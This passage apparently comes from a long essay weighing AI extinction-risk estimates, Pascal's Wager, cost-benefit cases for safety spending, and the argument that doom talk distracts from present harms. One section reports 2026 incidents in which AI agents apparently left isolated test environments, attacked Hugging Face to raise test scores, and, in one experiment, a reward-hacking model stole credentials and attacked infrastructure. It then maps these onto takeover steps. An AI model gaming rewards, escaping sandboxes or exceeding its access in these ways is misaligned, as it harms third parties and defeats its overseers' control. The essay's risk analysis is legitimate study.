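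At the other end, LeCun told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, sees "zero chance" of AI ending humanity, according to Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). Taken literally, Huang's figure has the same weakness as the strict atheist's, because it requires an argument that rules the disaster out completely. The psychologist Gary Marcus makes a narrower claim in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), where he rejects extinction by 2030 but accepts that AI poses many real risks.

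Some of this disagreement is about what intelligence can do. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if this continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. His reply answers anyone who doubts that machines will overtake us, but it is weaker against Pinker's point about experiments, because a brilliant mind might still have to wait months for test results.

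Discussion rarely brings the two sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which sceptics and worried forecasters argued at length. They began about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe and closed the gap by about one point. They were closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely damage humanity within the next thousand years, such as through a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. So part of the dispute is about how soon the damage would come and how bad it would be.

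### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence, because stating a probability does not justify it. They consider three ways a forecaster might supply that evidence.

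One way to estimate the probability of a disaster is to count similar cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Proposed reference classes for AI include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to show whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

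Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts, but AI's future depends on inventions and political decisions, for which there is no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if they are right, that assumption has no bearing on whether people could control such a machine.

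That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The written explanations contained no special knowledge that would account for the figures. Some forecasters speculated that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, and others that it might leave the Earth alone and look for resources in space.

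A good forecasting record might be a reason to trust people's estimates even if they can't explain them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasting scores barely penalize people for exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster overstates only one event in a hundred, and the penalty each time is small. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

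Their calculation mixes rare events with common ones, however, and a contest of only rare events would work much better. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated one-in-a-million events expects about ten to happen and will almost certainly see none. Tournament organizers could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks. But they couldn't show that a person who judges rare floods and bank failures well would also judge superintelligence well, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious problem.

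Narayanan and Kapoor do allow that success in predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting further milestones, and Narayanan is one of LEAP's many co-authors. By that standard, the superforecasters' low figures are somewhat less credible than they were. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the superforecasters in 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. One bad miss is not enough to judge a forecasting record, and people who underestimate progress don't necessarily underestimate danger, but the LEAP experts do think that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

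The critics also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research. Among those who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can become a sign of commitment. Forecasting contests attract people who already worry about extinction, and one popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens, so a cautious forecaster rounds up.

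There are also pressures to underestimate the risk. Kestin and Soares note that people who have chosen a career in AI may be inclined to underestimate its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey, found that many people who are highly skilled in machine learning know little about the core ideas of AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately set aside the reasons for underestimation. They argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their figures, and that a government shouldn't impose burdens on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

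They also have Pascal's Wager in mind. But a 1% chance of billions of deaths seems to justify drastic measures even to someone who doesn't treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss, so a made-up 1% can do a great deal of damage. They also doubt that officials know how to use such numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

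### Deciding without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk, and choose policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. They do not conclude that the risk is small. One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that a policy should also be worth having if the risk is high.

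That reply is right about the symmetry, because LeCun's "tiny" is also an estimate, and neither he nor Hubinger has any past superintelligences to base an estimate on. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) treat going from "we are unsure" to "don't worry" as a common mistake among sceptics. But the argument from uncertainty counts against Yampolskiy's own 99.9% at least as strongly as against LeCun's figure.

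People who refuse to give a number usually act as if they had one. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, calls the estimates "just guessing", but *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) reports that she considers the risk "not zero" and wants it to have the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody would give that priority to a one-in-a-quadrillion risk unless they were reasoning as Pascal did. Inaction can also imply a probability. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would certainly prevent a £1 billion loss if the danger were real. Someone who rejects it purely because of the cost is acting as though the danger has less than one chance in 1,000 of being real. Real precautions are seldom certain to work, and people may object to them for other reasons, so one can't always infer a probability from a decision. The decision still depends on how likely the disaster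 is, whether or not anyone states a number.

Safety decisions often rest on rough figures. A doctoral researcher whom Marcus quotes suggests starting with the decision and asking how high the probability would have to be to change it. Suppose a dam's owner must make repairs if the chance of collapse is above 1 in 10,000 a year. An engineer whose estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 doesn't need a better figure, because even the lowest estimate is above that threshold. If the estimates ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, more inspection would be worth paying for.

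Stuart Russell applies this approach to AI in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He argues that if people accept a one in ten million annual chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be at most one in 100 million. He concludes that AI systems are at least 100,000 times too dangerous. The comparison is more useful for setting a limit than for showing that AI exceeds it. Nuclear engineers can test pumps and valves and work out how failures combine, but Russell's figure of 100,000 depends on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

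*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that another advantage of publishing probabilities is that people can see who predicts AI progress accurately. This works for milestones but not for extinction, so a person's record on milestones is at best indirect evidence of how accurate their extinction estimates are.

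A single number can also hide its author's uncertainty. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warned that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9% has an average estimate of 10%, although they don't believe the risk is 10%. If they must decide today, under expected utility theory they should use the average. If they can wait and learn which figure is right, doing so may be worth more than any other action.

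### What the 2026 incidents add

Until recently, most of the evidence about how an AI would behave if it escaped human control came from toy examples and laboratory tests. In November 2025, El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or intractable, lethal misalignment (a lasting mismatch between a system's goals and people's). Part of that list seems out of date after the incidents of 2026.

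*Is This the Singularity?* reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July to get better test scores, nobody noticed them leaving their supposedly isolated test environment. The Financial Express describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model in a setting where it could exploit flaws in its reward system. During later security tests, the model broke out of a simulated environment, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to finish its task. The table compares these two cases with the steps of the loss-of-control argument.

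| Step in the argument | What the two cases add |
|---|---|
| The system pursues something people did not intend | Strong support. The agents went after a good score by means their developers had not wanted. |
| It seeks access, resources or its own survival as a means | Partial support. The systems gained access they weren't supposed to have, but did not show that they would protect themselves. |
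| It improves itself very quickly | None. |
| People notice and try to correct it | Some support for doubting that they would notice in time. |
| It resists and wins | None. |

*Media Monitor* (2026) lists four skills that Irving thinks an AI would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. The agents in the Hugging Face attack hacked, coordinated and tried to hide what they were doing. But this falls far short of hiding a plan against humanity, and stealing test answers is much easier than surviving a determined effort to shut them down.

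Other evidence concerns whether AI can improve itself. *Is This the Singularity?* cites Anthropic's report that its models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026. The Financial Express reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend into AI improving itself. El Louadi had argued that people, not models, came up with every major design breakthrough from 2023 to 2025. Anthropic's figure doesn't refute that, but it weakens the claim that machines contribute little to their own development. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* still describes self-improving AI as a research goal, not an inevitability.

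LeCun interprets the July attack differently. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he says the agents did what people had designed them to do, in an environment that nobody had isolated properly. He may well be right about the isolation. But the argument about superintelligence allows for human error, and a safe system would not have attacked another company just because it could. Better isolation reduces the opportunities for an attack but doesn't determine what a system will do when it gets one.

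How far such an event should change someone's estimate depends on how much more likely it is if AI eventually kills everyone than if it doesn't. Suppose it is three times as likely (the figure is invented). Bayes' rule then raises an estimate of 50% to 75%, and one of 0.1% to about 0.3%. Someone who agrees with LeCun that careless engineering would produce such incidents either way should hardly change their estimate. The same break-in can therefore alarm one expert and not another, even if both have taken it into account.

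### Unreliable and Pascalian probabilities

A doctor may be unable to say whether a lump has a 2% or a 40% chance of being cancer, but a biopsy will improve the estimate, and the decision to operate depends on the result. Pascal's advice is the same for any probability above zero that God exists, so a better estimate within that range would not change it.

The estimates for AI resemble the doctor's in this respect, although no single test could settle the matter. The LEAP experts' median rises fivefold when they assume rapid progress instead of slow. If more capable models broke rules less often, even when they had the chance, Hubinger would have a reason to lower his figure. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that none of these estimates is good enough to justify a law, but that alone would not make them Pascalian.

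An argument for acting on superintelligence risk becomes Pascalian when the person making it would give the same advice whatever the probability was. Hubinger estimates the risk at 10% and LeCun at no more than 0.01%, a thousandth of that. Someone who wants to halt AI development at 10% but would drop the demand at 0.01% is relying on the probability, so LeCun can try to change their mind with evidence. If they would make the same demand at 0.01%, and again at Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰, they are relying on the stakes alone. If they quote 10% in public, refuting that figure would not change their demand.

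## When a small chance of disaster justifies action

Arguments about extinction involve enormous numbers of lives, and many people therefore take them for versions of Pascal's Wager. Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, argued that this reaction is a mistake. In his view, Pascal's reasoning failed because the probability was tiny and because other gods, about equally improbable, offered the opposite reward for the same act. The size of the payoff was not a flaw, but people who hear of a huge payoff tend to assume the other faults without checking for them. Yudkowsky's usual example was cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. A sceptic who thinks it won't work should explain what is wrong with the biology, because the prospect of a thousand extra years of life does not show that the chance of getting them is small.

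This is right, but it doesn't oblige anyone to trust a speaker who describes a vast payoff and never mentions a probability, as swindlers do. One of Yudkowsky's own examples is also awkward. After he said that physics might allow civilizations to last forever, someone accused him of Pascalian reasoning. He replied that the idea deserves a fair amount of probability on its merits. Perhaps it does, but his critic had a point, because if the future could be infinitely valuable, a probability of one in a trillion would lead to the same conclusion.

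### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) holds in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule of risk management when they treat many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

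His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied them had argued that it was too cold to launch. NASA officials said they were appalled, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management told the inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Shuttles flew 135 missions and two crews died, so the engineers were much closer, although they had no long series of launches to count then.

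Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude benchmark for AI risk. Airlines have about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as the highest risk anyone should accept from a technology that could cause human extinction.

The rule has no obvious stopping point, though, and without one it leads to Pascal's mugger. NASA's target risk was 1 in 100,000 for seven people. Scaled in proportion to eight billion people, that becomes 1 in 114 trillion. Nobody could show that a new technology is that safe, and for a bigger disaster the acceptable risk would be even smaller.

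Price calls the mugging a reasonable objection and gives two answers. The first is that people in practice have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and a stranger in an alley has none. The second is that he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI at present, because the probabilities experts give are "very far from tiny". The first answer is weaker for AI than for the shuttle, because the engineers had designed the seals they were worried about, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence and leading researchers disagree about it. The second depends on giving the experts' estimates some weight, which critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to do.

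Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it could mean losing everything, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Criminal courts also put the burden on those who would restrict freedom, and accept that some guilty people go free in order to avoid convicting the innocent. But a court has only a few verdicts to choose from, while a government can respond to a risk in many ways. Studying a danger costs far less than banning a technology, so the same probability may justify the study and not the ban.

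### Counting only the living

A precaution is worth its price, by the ordinary standard of cost-benefit analysis, if

d × L > C

where d is the amount by which it lowers the probability of disaster, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost. To compare lives with money, US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million. Nobody arrives at this figure by asking what a person would pay to avoid certain death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

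Imagine a policy that cuts the risk of a disaster that would kill all 340 million people in the United States from 1% to 0.9%. It saves

0.001 × 340,000,000 = 340,000

expected lives, worth $3.4 trillion. This counts no future generations and nobody outside the country. A different policy, which cuts the risk by one in a trillion, saves 0.00034 expected lives, worth $3,400. That would hardly pay for the meeting to discuss it.

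If the one-in-a-trillion policy costs $1 billion, its supporters can justify it only by counting future people, and they need about 100 trillion of them. Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives is enough, since it raises the policy's value to $100 billion. His larger estimate of 10⁵² would justify the policy at any price a government could pay. That reasoning is Pascalian, because it no longer matters how much the policy reduces the risk. The size of the reduction still matters for the policy that cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. If that cut were a thousand times smaller, it would be worth $3.4 billion to people now alive, and a government paying $100 billion for it should stop.

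The $3.4 trillion figure probably overstates what Americans would pay. It comes to $10,000 per person, which many people don't have, and agencies derive the value of a life from much smaller risks. But even a tenth of that figure is $340 billion.

Shulman and Thornley make a more realistic version of this calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which considers nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Using estimates by Toby Ord, they put an American's risk of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They propose precautions including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to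 cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, that cut saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley deliberately use low figures for the benefits. They value a life at $7 million, assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and discount that benefit by 7% a year. The benefit still comes to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

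The claimed cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a vast number of worlds that match what people know about this one, and claiming that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They find this plausible, but offer no measurement. By their own low figures, the package would not be worth its cost if the true cut were below about 0.06 points. The estimate is also weak evidence about AI in particular, since AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. But because that sum is fairly small, the AI work would pay for itself at the same valuation if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

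In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates how much a country should spend on AI risk alone. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety before a single moment of danger about ten years away. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The first dollar spent on safety would then bring about $3 of benefit, so spending should rise until the last dollar brings only $1 of benefit.

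| Assumption | Best annual spending on safety, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| Main case (1% risk) | 15.8% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% |
| 0.1% risk | Nothing |
| 1% risk, of which spending can remove at most a fifth | 5.9% |
| 1% risk, also counting one future generation | 29.5% |

At a risk of 0.1%, the first dollar spent yields only about 30 cents of benefit, so the best policy is to spend nothing. A Pascalian argument would never support spending nothing. The last row adds only one future generation, as large as the present one, which shows that caring about future people needn't be Pascalian either.

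Jones had to guess how well the spending would work, because nobody has data on how much safety a billion dollars buys. He therefore ran the model 10 million times with different values for the main assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income across the runs, but it was zero in a third of them. Because this average depends on guesses, nobody should use it to set a budget. It gives better support to his looser claim to Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

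A high risk of extinction does not always strengthen the case for prevention. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents a model in which people who expect humanity to die out become more impatient, because they would rather consume now than save for a future that may never come. They therefore value the future less and have less reason to pay to protect it. The value of a precaution also depends on how much it reduces the risk, and people may be unable to reduce even a large risk.

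### The difference one person makes

The Pascal's Wager objection is stronger against individuals than against governments, because a donor or a researcher can't expect to lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley claims that he can make it land heads in exchange for the victim's wallet. When the victim protests that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, the stranger answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. But handing over the wallet is still very unlikely to change how the coin lands.

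The victim should keep the wallet, because the stranger has given no reason to think that handing it over has more than a minuscule chance of making a difference. A donation or a career should likewise be judged by its chance of making a difference, regardless of how likely the disaster is.

Ozy Brennan, who writes Thing of Things, asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave answers like 10%, 20% and 50%, and nobody said one in a sextillion. Brennan's own guess is perhaps 1%, roughly the share of people with red hair, and people reason about such chances all the time. Brennan adds that developers of malaria vaccines or sodium-ion batteries would be baffled if asked whether their work might kill everyone on Earth, whereas many people who build AI say theirs might. Brennan's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks fear of AI depends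 on a minuscule probability of disaster, but it doesn't answer Thornley. One of Brennan's readers pointed out that even if the total risk is large, a typical person's influence on it may be tiny.

Robert Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had tried to put a number on that influence. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, described what a person working on the problem might believe. There is a 10% chance that people will create a superintelligence within a century. A team of five who spend their working lives on safety would raise the chance of solving the problem by 0.3 percentage points. The team's chance of making the difference is then

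0.1 × 0.003 = 0.0003,

or 0.03%, and each member's share is 0.006%, about one in 17,000.

If success would save the eight billion people now alive, that share is worth 480,000 expected lives. Wiblin accepts that the inputs could be far too optimistic, and the one about the team certainly could be. He checked it by noting that five people would increase the effort then going into the problem by a fifth, but the field has grown a great deal since 2015, so five people now add much less. If the estimate is a thousand times too high, a career is still worth 480 expected lives, which is more than most people save. If it is a billion times too high, the career is worth almost nothing unless future generations are counted too.

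### Voting, flying and crossing the road

People accept a small chance of making a difference in many other parts of life. In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, Wiblin put the chance that a volunteer in a US presidential campaign will swing the result at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He had never heard anyone reject volunteering merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff, though people may think it is a waste of time.

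Voting can make sense even when one vote is very unlikely to decide an election, because the result affects so many people. If a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive, and the better candidate would leave each of 340 million people $50 better off, then voting for that candidate is worth $1,700 to the country in expectation. A larger electorate lowers the chance that one vote decides the result, but it also means the result affects more people.

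*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that nobody should use the word "Pascalian" for a probability above one in a million, and it gives other examples of precautions against unlikely disasters. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet airliners carry a spare engine and pilots practise landing without one. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to cause extinction, although the chance of one hitting the Earth this century is between one in a million and one in 10 million.

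It also describes a problem with ignoring small probabilities. By its rough estimate, crossing a road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million, so a person who ignores risks below 1 in 100,000 would never bother to look. But someone who crosses one road a day without looking for 70 years has nearly a one in five chance of serious injury. Wiblin noticed the same problem with groups, where a threshold can rule out joining a project for one person but not for a hundred people considering it together.

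A reader of *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* proposed that even a one-in-a-trillion chance is not Pascalian if it rests on good evidence, as it might for a new telescope that tracks asteroids. On this view, a small probability is suspect when someone made it up, because the true figure could be many powers of ten lower. This fits the way people dismiss Pascal's mugger but take astronomers seriously. It also weakens the case for AI safety work, where estimates of one person's influence are much closer to made-up numbers than to astronomers' estimates. The comparison with voting therefore supports such work only up to a point.

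### Do small contributions add up?

Many people's small efforts to reduce the risk from AI may add up, as votes do when officials count them. If so, it would be foolish for everyone to refuse to help because each person's share is small. A reader made this argument in a comment on Thornley's post. If 10,000 people can together lower the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by an average of one in a million, which saves an expected 8,000 lives among people now alive.

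One can test whether a contribution is part of something substantial by multiplying it by the number of people who could make it. Bostrom's smallest cut in risk was 10⁻²⁰. If all eight billion people on Earth each cut the risk by that much, the total reduction would be less than one in 10 billion. Unlike the contributions in the example of 10,000 people, contributions that small never add up to a worthwhile project.

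The combined effect of useful contributions can be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects many people, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilization, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an escape, and better monitoring would halve the chance that an escape leads to disaster. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other would remove only a quarter of a point. People's contributions probably diminish in the same way, so a newcomer to a crowded field should expect to achieve less than the average person already in it.

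Thornley thinks that an individual's chance of making a difference is still high enough to justify action, partly because everyone is within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. But people who want the opposite have similar access. He is more confident about governments. In the discussion under the post, he agreed that if the danger is great, it is safe to assume that the US government could do something about it. The gap between the total risk and how much of it one can reduce therefore matters a great deal to someone choosing a career, but much less to a legislature.

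### Which way the effect goes

Unlike campaign volunteers, who know which candidate their work helps, people who work on AI safety can't always be sure that they are making AI safer. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Cohen calls the predictions of doom "rank speculation" and says that equally plausible stories point the other way. For example, AI might bring about utopia, in which case people should hurry to develop it. He also observes that many researchers who worry about safety are helping to advance AI.

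Doubt about the direction of an effect makes the expected benefit smaller without necessarily removing it. If a research programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in 1,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected cut is

(0.6 × 0.001) − (0.4 × 0.001) = 0.0002,

or one in 5,000. For the 340 million people in the earlier example, this is still worth $680 billion.

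Thing of Things gives another reason for caution, the optimizer's curse. Every estimate of how much good an action will do contains errors, and the option that looks best is likely to be one whose errors make it look better than it is. If someone badly estimates the value of ten equally good projects, the one they rank first will be the one they overestimated most. This also supports shrinking rough estimates more than precise ones, as Karnofsky proposed.

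If we count only people now alive, it is also unclear whether delaying superintelligence would help them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Everyone alive will eventually die without a great advance in medicine, so in his models it is often better to accept even a high probability of catastrophe. The interests of the living are a good argument for paying to make AI safer but a much less certain one for a long pause, and some people who want such a pause must be relying on the value of later generations.

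### Arguments that need the far future

The Pascal's Wager objection is strongest against people who would keep paying for a precaution even when it costs far more than it is worth to people alive today and the next generation or two. To justify the expense, they have to count the enormous future populations Bostrom describes, and the probability that those populations will ever exist may itself be very small.

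A high estimate of the danger makes this worse. If humanity had a 17% chance of dying out in every century, it would have less than one chance in 100 million of lasting another 10,000 years. Even Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ lives requires humanity to survive for a billion years. Anyone who expects such a future has to believe that the risk will later fall almost to zero. Some people do believe this, and call the present a "time of perils". They can add that even a 1% chance of being right leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives out of 10⁵². But the same reply would work with a chance of one in a trillion, which would leave 10⁴⁰, so the reply is Pascalian in the sense that matters here. It may still be correct, since the alternatives to fanaticism also have serious problems.

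Shulman and Thornley think that governments, at least, should not act on the argument from future generations. They say it "overshoots", because it would also justify heavy taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care for the sake of minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would throw out any government that tried this. They also think that little would be lost by refusing, because the most effective precautions are already worth buying for the sake of people alive today, and each further one achieves less. They would let concern for the distant future influence policy as far as citizens are willing to pay for it. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild civilization.

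## The argument that existential risk distracts from present harms

When a government funds AI safety, it takes money, and the time of ministers and legislators, from something else. Critics think much of that money and time would otherwise help people whom AI already harms. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that most researchers who warn of extinction are sincere. They object that these researchers have not considered how their public warnings affect research, company priorities and regulation.

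### What the critics think people neglect

In June 2023, the editors of Nature argued that talk of doom feeds a race between nations to build AI, which attracts investment, weakens calls for regulation and speeds up the development of AI weapons. They said such talk also lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion (both arguments summarized in Swoboda and colleagues). The editors wanted "serious discussion about actual risks" instead (quoted in Price).

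Timnit Gebru called the talk a diversion that same month. She also questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI to warning about it. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch named misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy as the problems to work on. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts money and legislators' attention. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, sees power as the main neglected problem. El Louadi quotes her as saying in November 2025 that AI is already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power.

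In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, 2024), Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender list many harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Employers use software that cheats workers of wages, and low-paid contractors label disturbing material so that chatbots can avoid producing it. Hanna and Bender also argue that language models can't reason, and compare them to the Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. That comparison is less convincing now, since AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. But the harms they list don't depend on it, because police using a very capable system can still arrest the wrong person.

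*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) lists bias, misinformation, invented facts, threats to privacy and the displacement of human artists among AI's present harms. In one of its examples, a US court fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had made up. In another, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses depending on the patient's race or gender. Jecker and colleagues also worry about people missing from the data. The World Economic Forum reported in 2018 that about 90% of people in Mozambique had no internet access and that the average household there produced no digital data, so systems that learn from such data may not reflect the needs of people there. Jecker and colleagues want people to keep considering existential risk from AI, but alongside these harms, the benefits of AI for medicine, and other threats such as nuclear war and drug-resistant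 infections.

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that political leaders use existential risk to divert attention from their failure to deal with AI's present problems. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organization that investigates discrimination, election misinformation, the spread of data centres and the conditions of the workers who train AI. El Louadi fears that the public will come to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting an apocalypse.

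### How a distraction might work

These critics describe at least five mechanisms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Richards and colleagues explain how concern about extinction could draw limited attention away from present harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only a few risks, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about, so one frightening topic can dominate discussion. They add that prioritizing extinction risk may hinder work on known harms, but that work on those harms does not hinder efforts to prevent extinction.

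Scarce time and attention alone don't show that work on existential risk distracts from present harms but not the reverse. If a committee has ten hours for AI, an hour on biased hiring software is an hour it can't spend on loss of control. Richards and colleagues also need to claim that work on present harms makes extinction less likely, and they do argue for this. For example, teaching people to resist manipulation by today's AI would help them resist a more capable system later. The claim is plausible for work on manipulation but much less plausible for work on wage theft.

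If warnings about extinction drew scarce attention away from present harms, coverage of those harms would fall when extinction was in the news and recover afterwards. This is hard to test. For example, a newspaper might print ten stories a month about AI, all on present harms, and then 30 after an alarm about extinction, of which 12 are about extinction (the figures are invented). The share of stories about present harms has fallen from 100% to 60%, but their number has risen from 10 to 18. Even that rise doesn't rule out distraction, because the newspaper might have printed 25 such stories without the alarm. Experiments avoid this problem by comparing people who saw an alarming story with people who didn't, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found no distraction among people who read such headlines. Legislators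 could still give less time to present harms, even if readers remain as worried about them.

A second possibility is that companies warn of doom as a form of advertising. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* argues that frightening stories draw bigger audiences than happy ones, and that companies have learned to use this. Investors may also be attracted to a machine described as powerful enough to end the world. If advertising were the motive, warnings would cluster around product launches and fundraising, and would come mostly from people with something to sell. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But Meta's leaders, who also had AI to promote, did not, and Hinton left Google before giving his warning.

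A company could use talk of doom to attract investors without causing any official to drop an inquiry into wrongful arrests, so such advertising is not in itself a distraction. CSIS, a Washington think tank, worries that exaggerated fear will lead to unnecessary rules, whereas most people who make the distraction argument fear that there will be too few.

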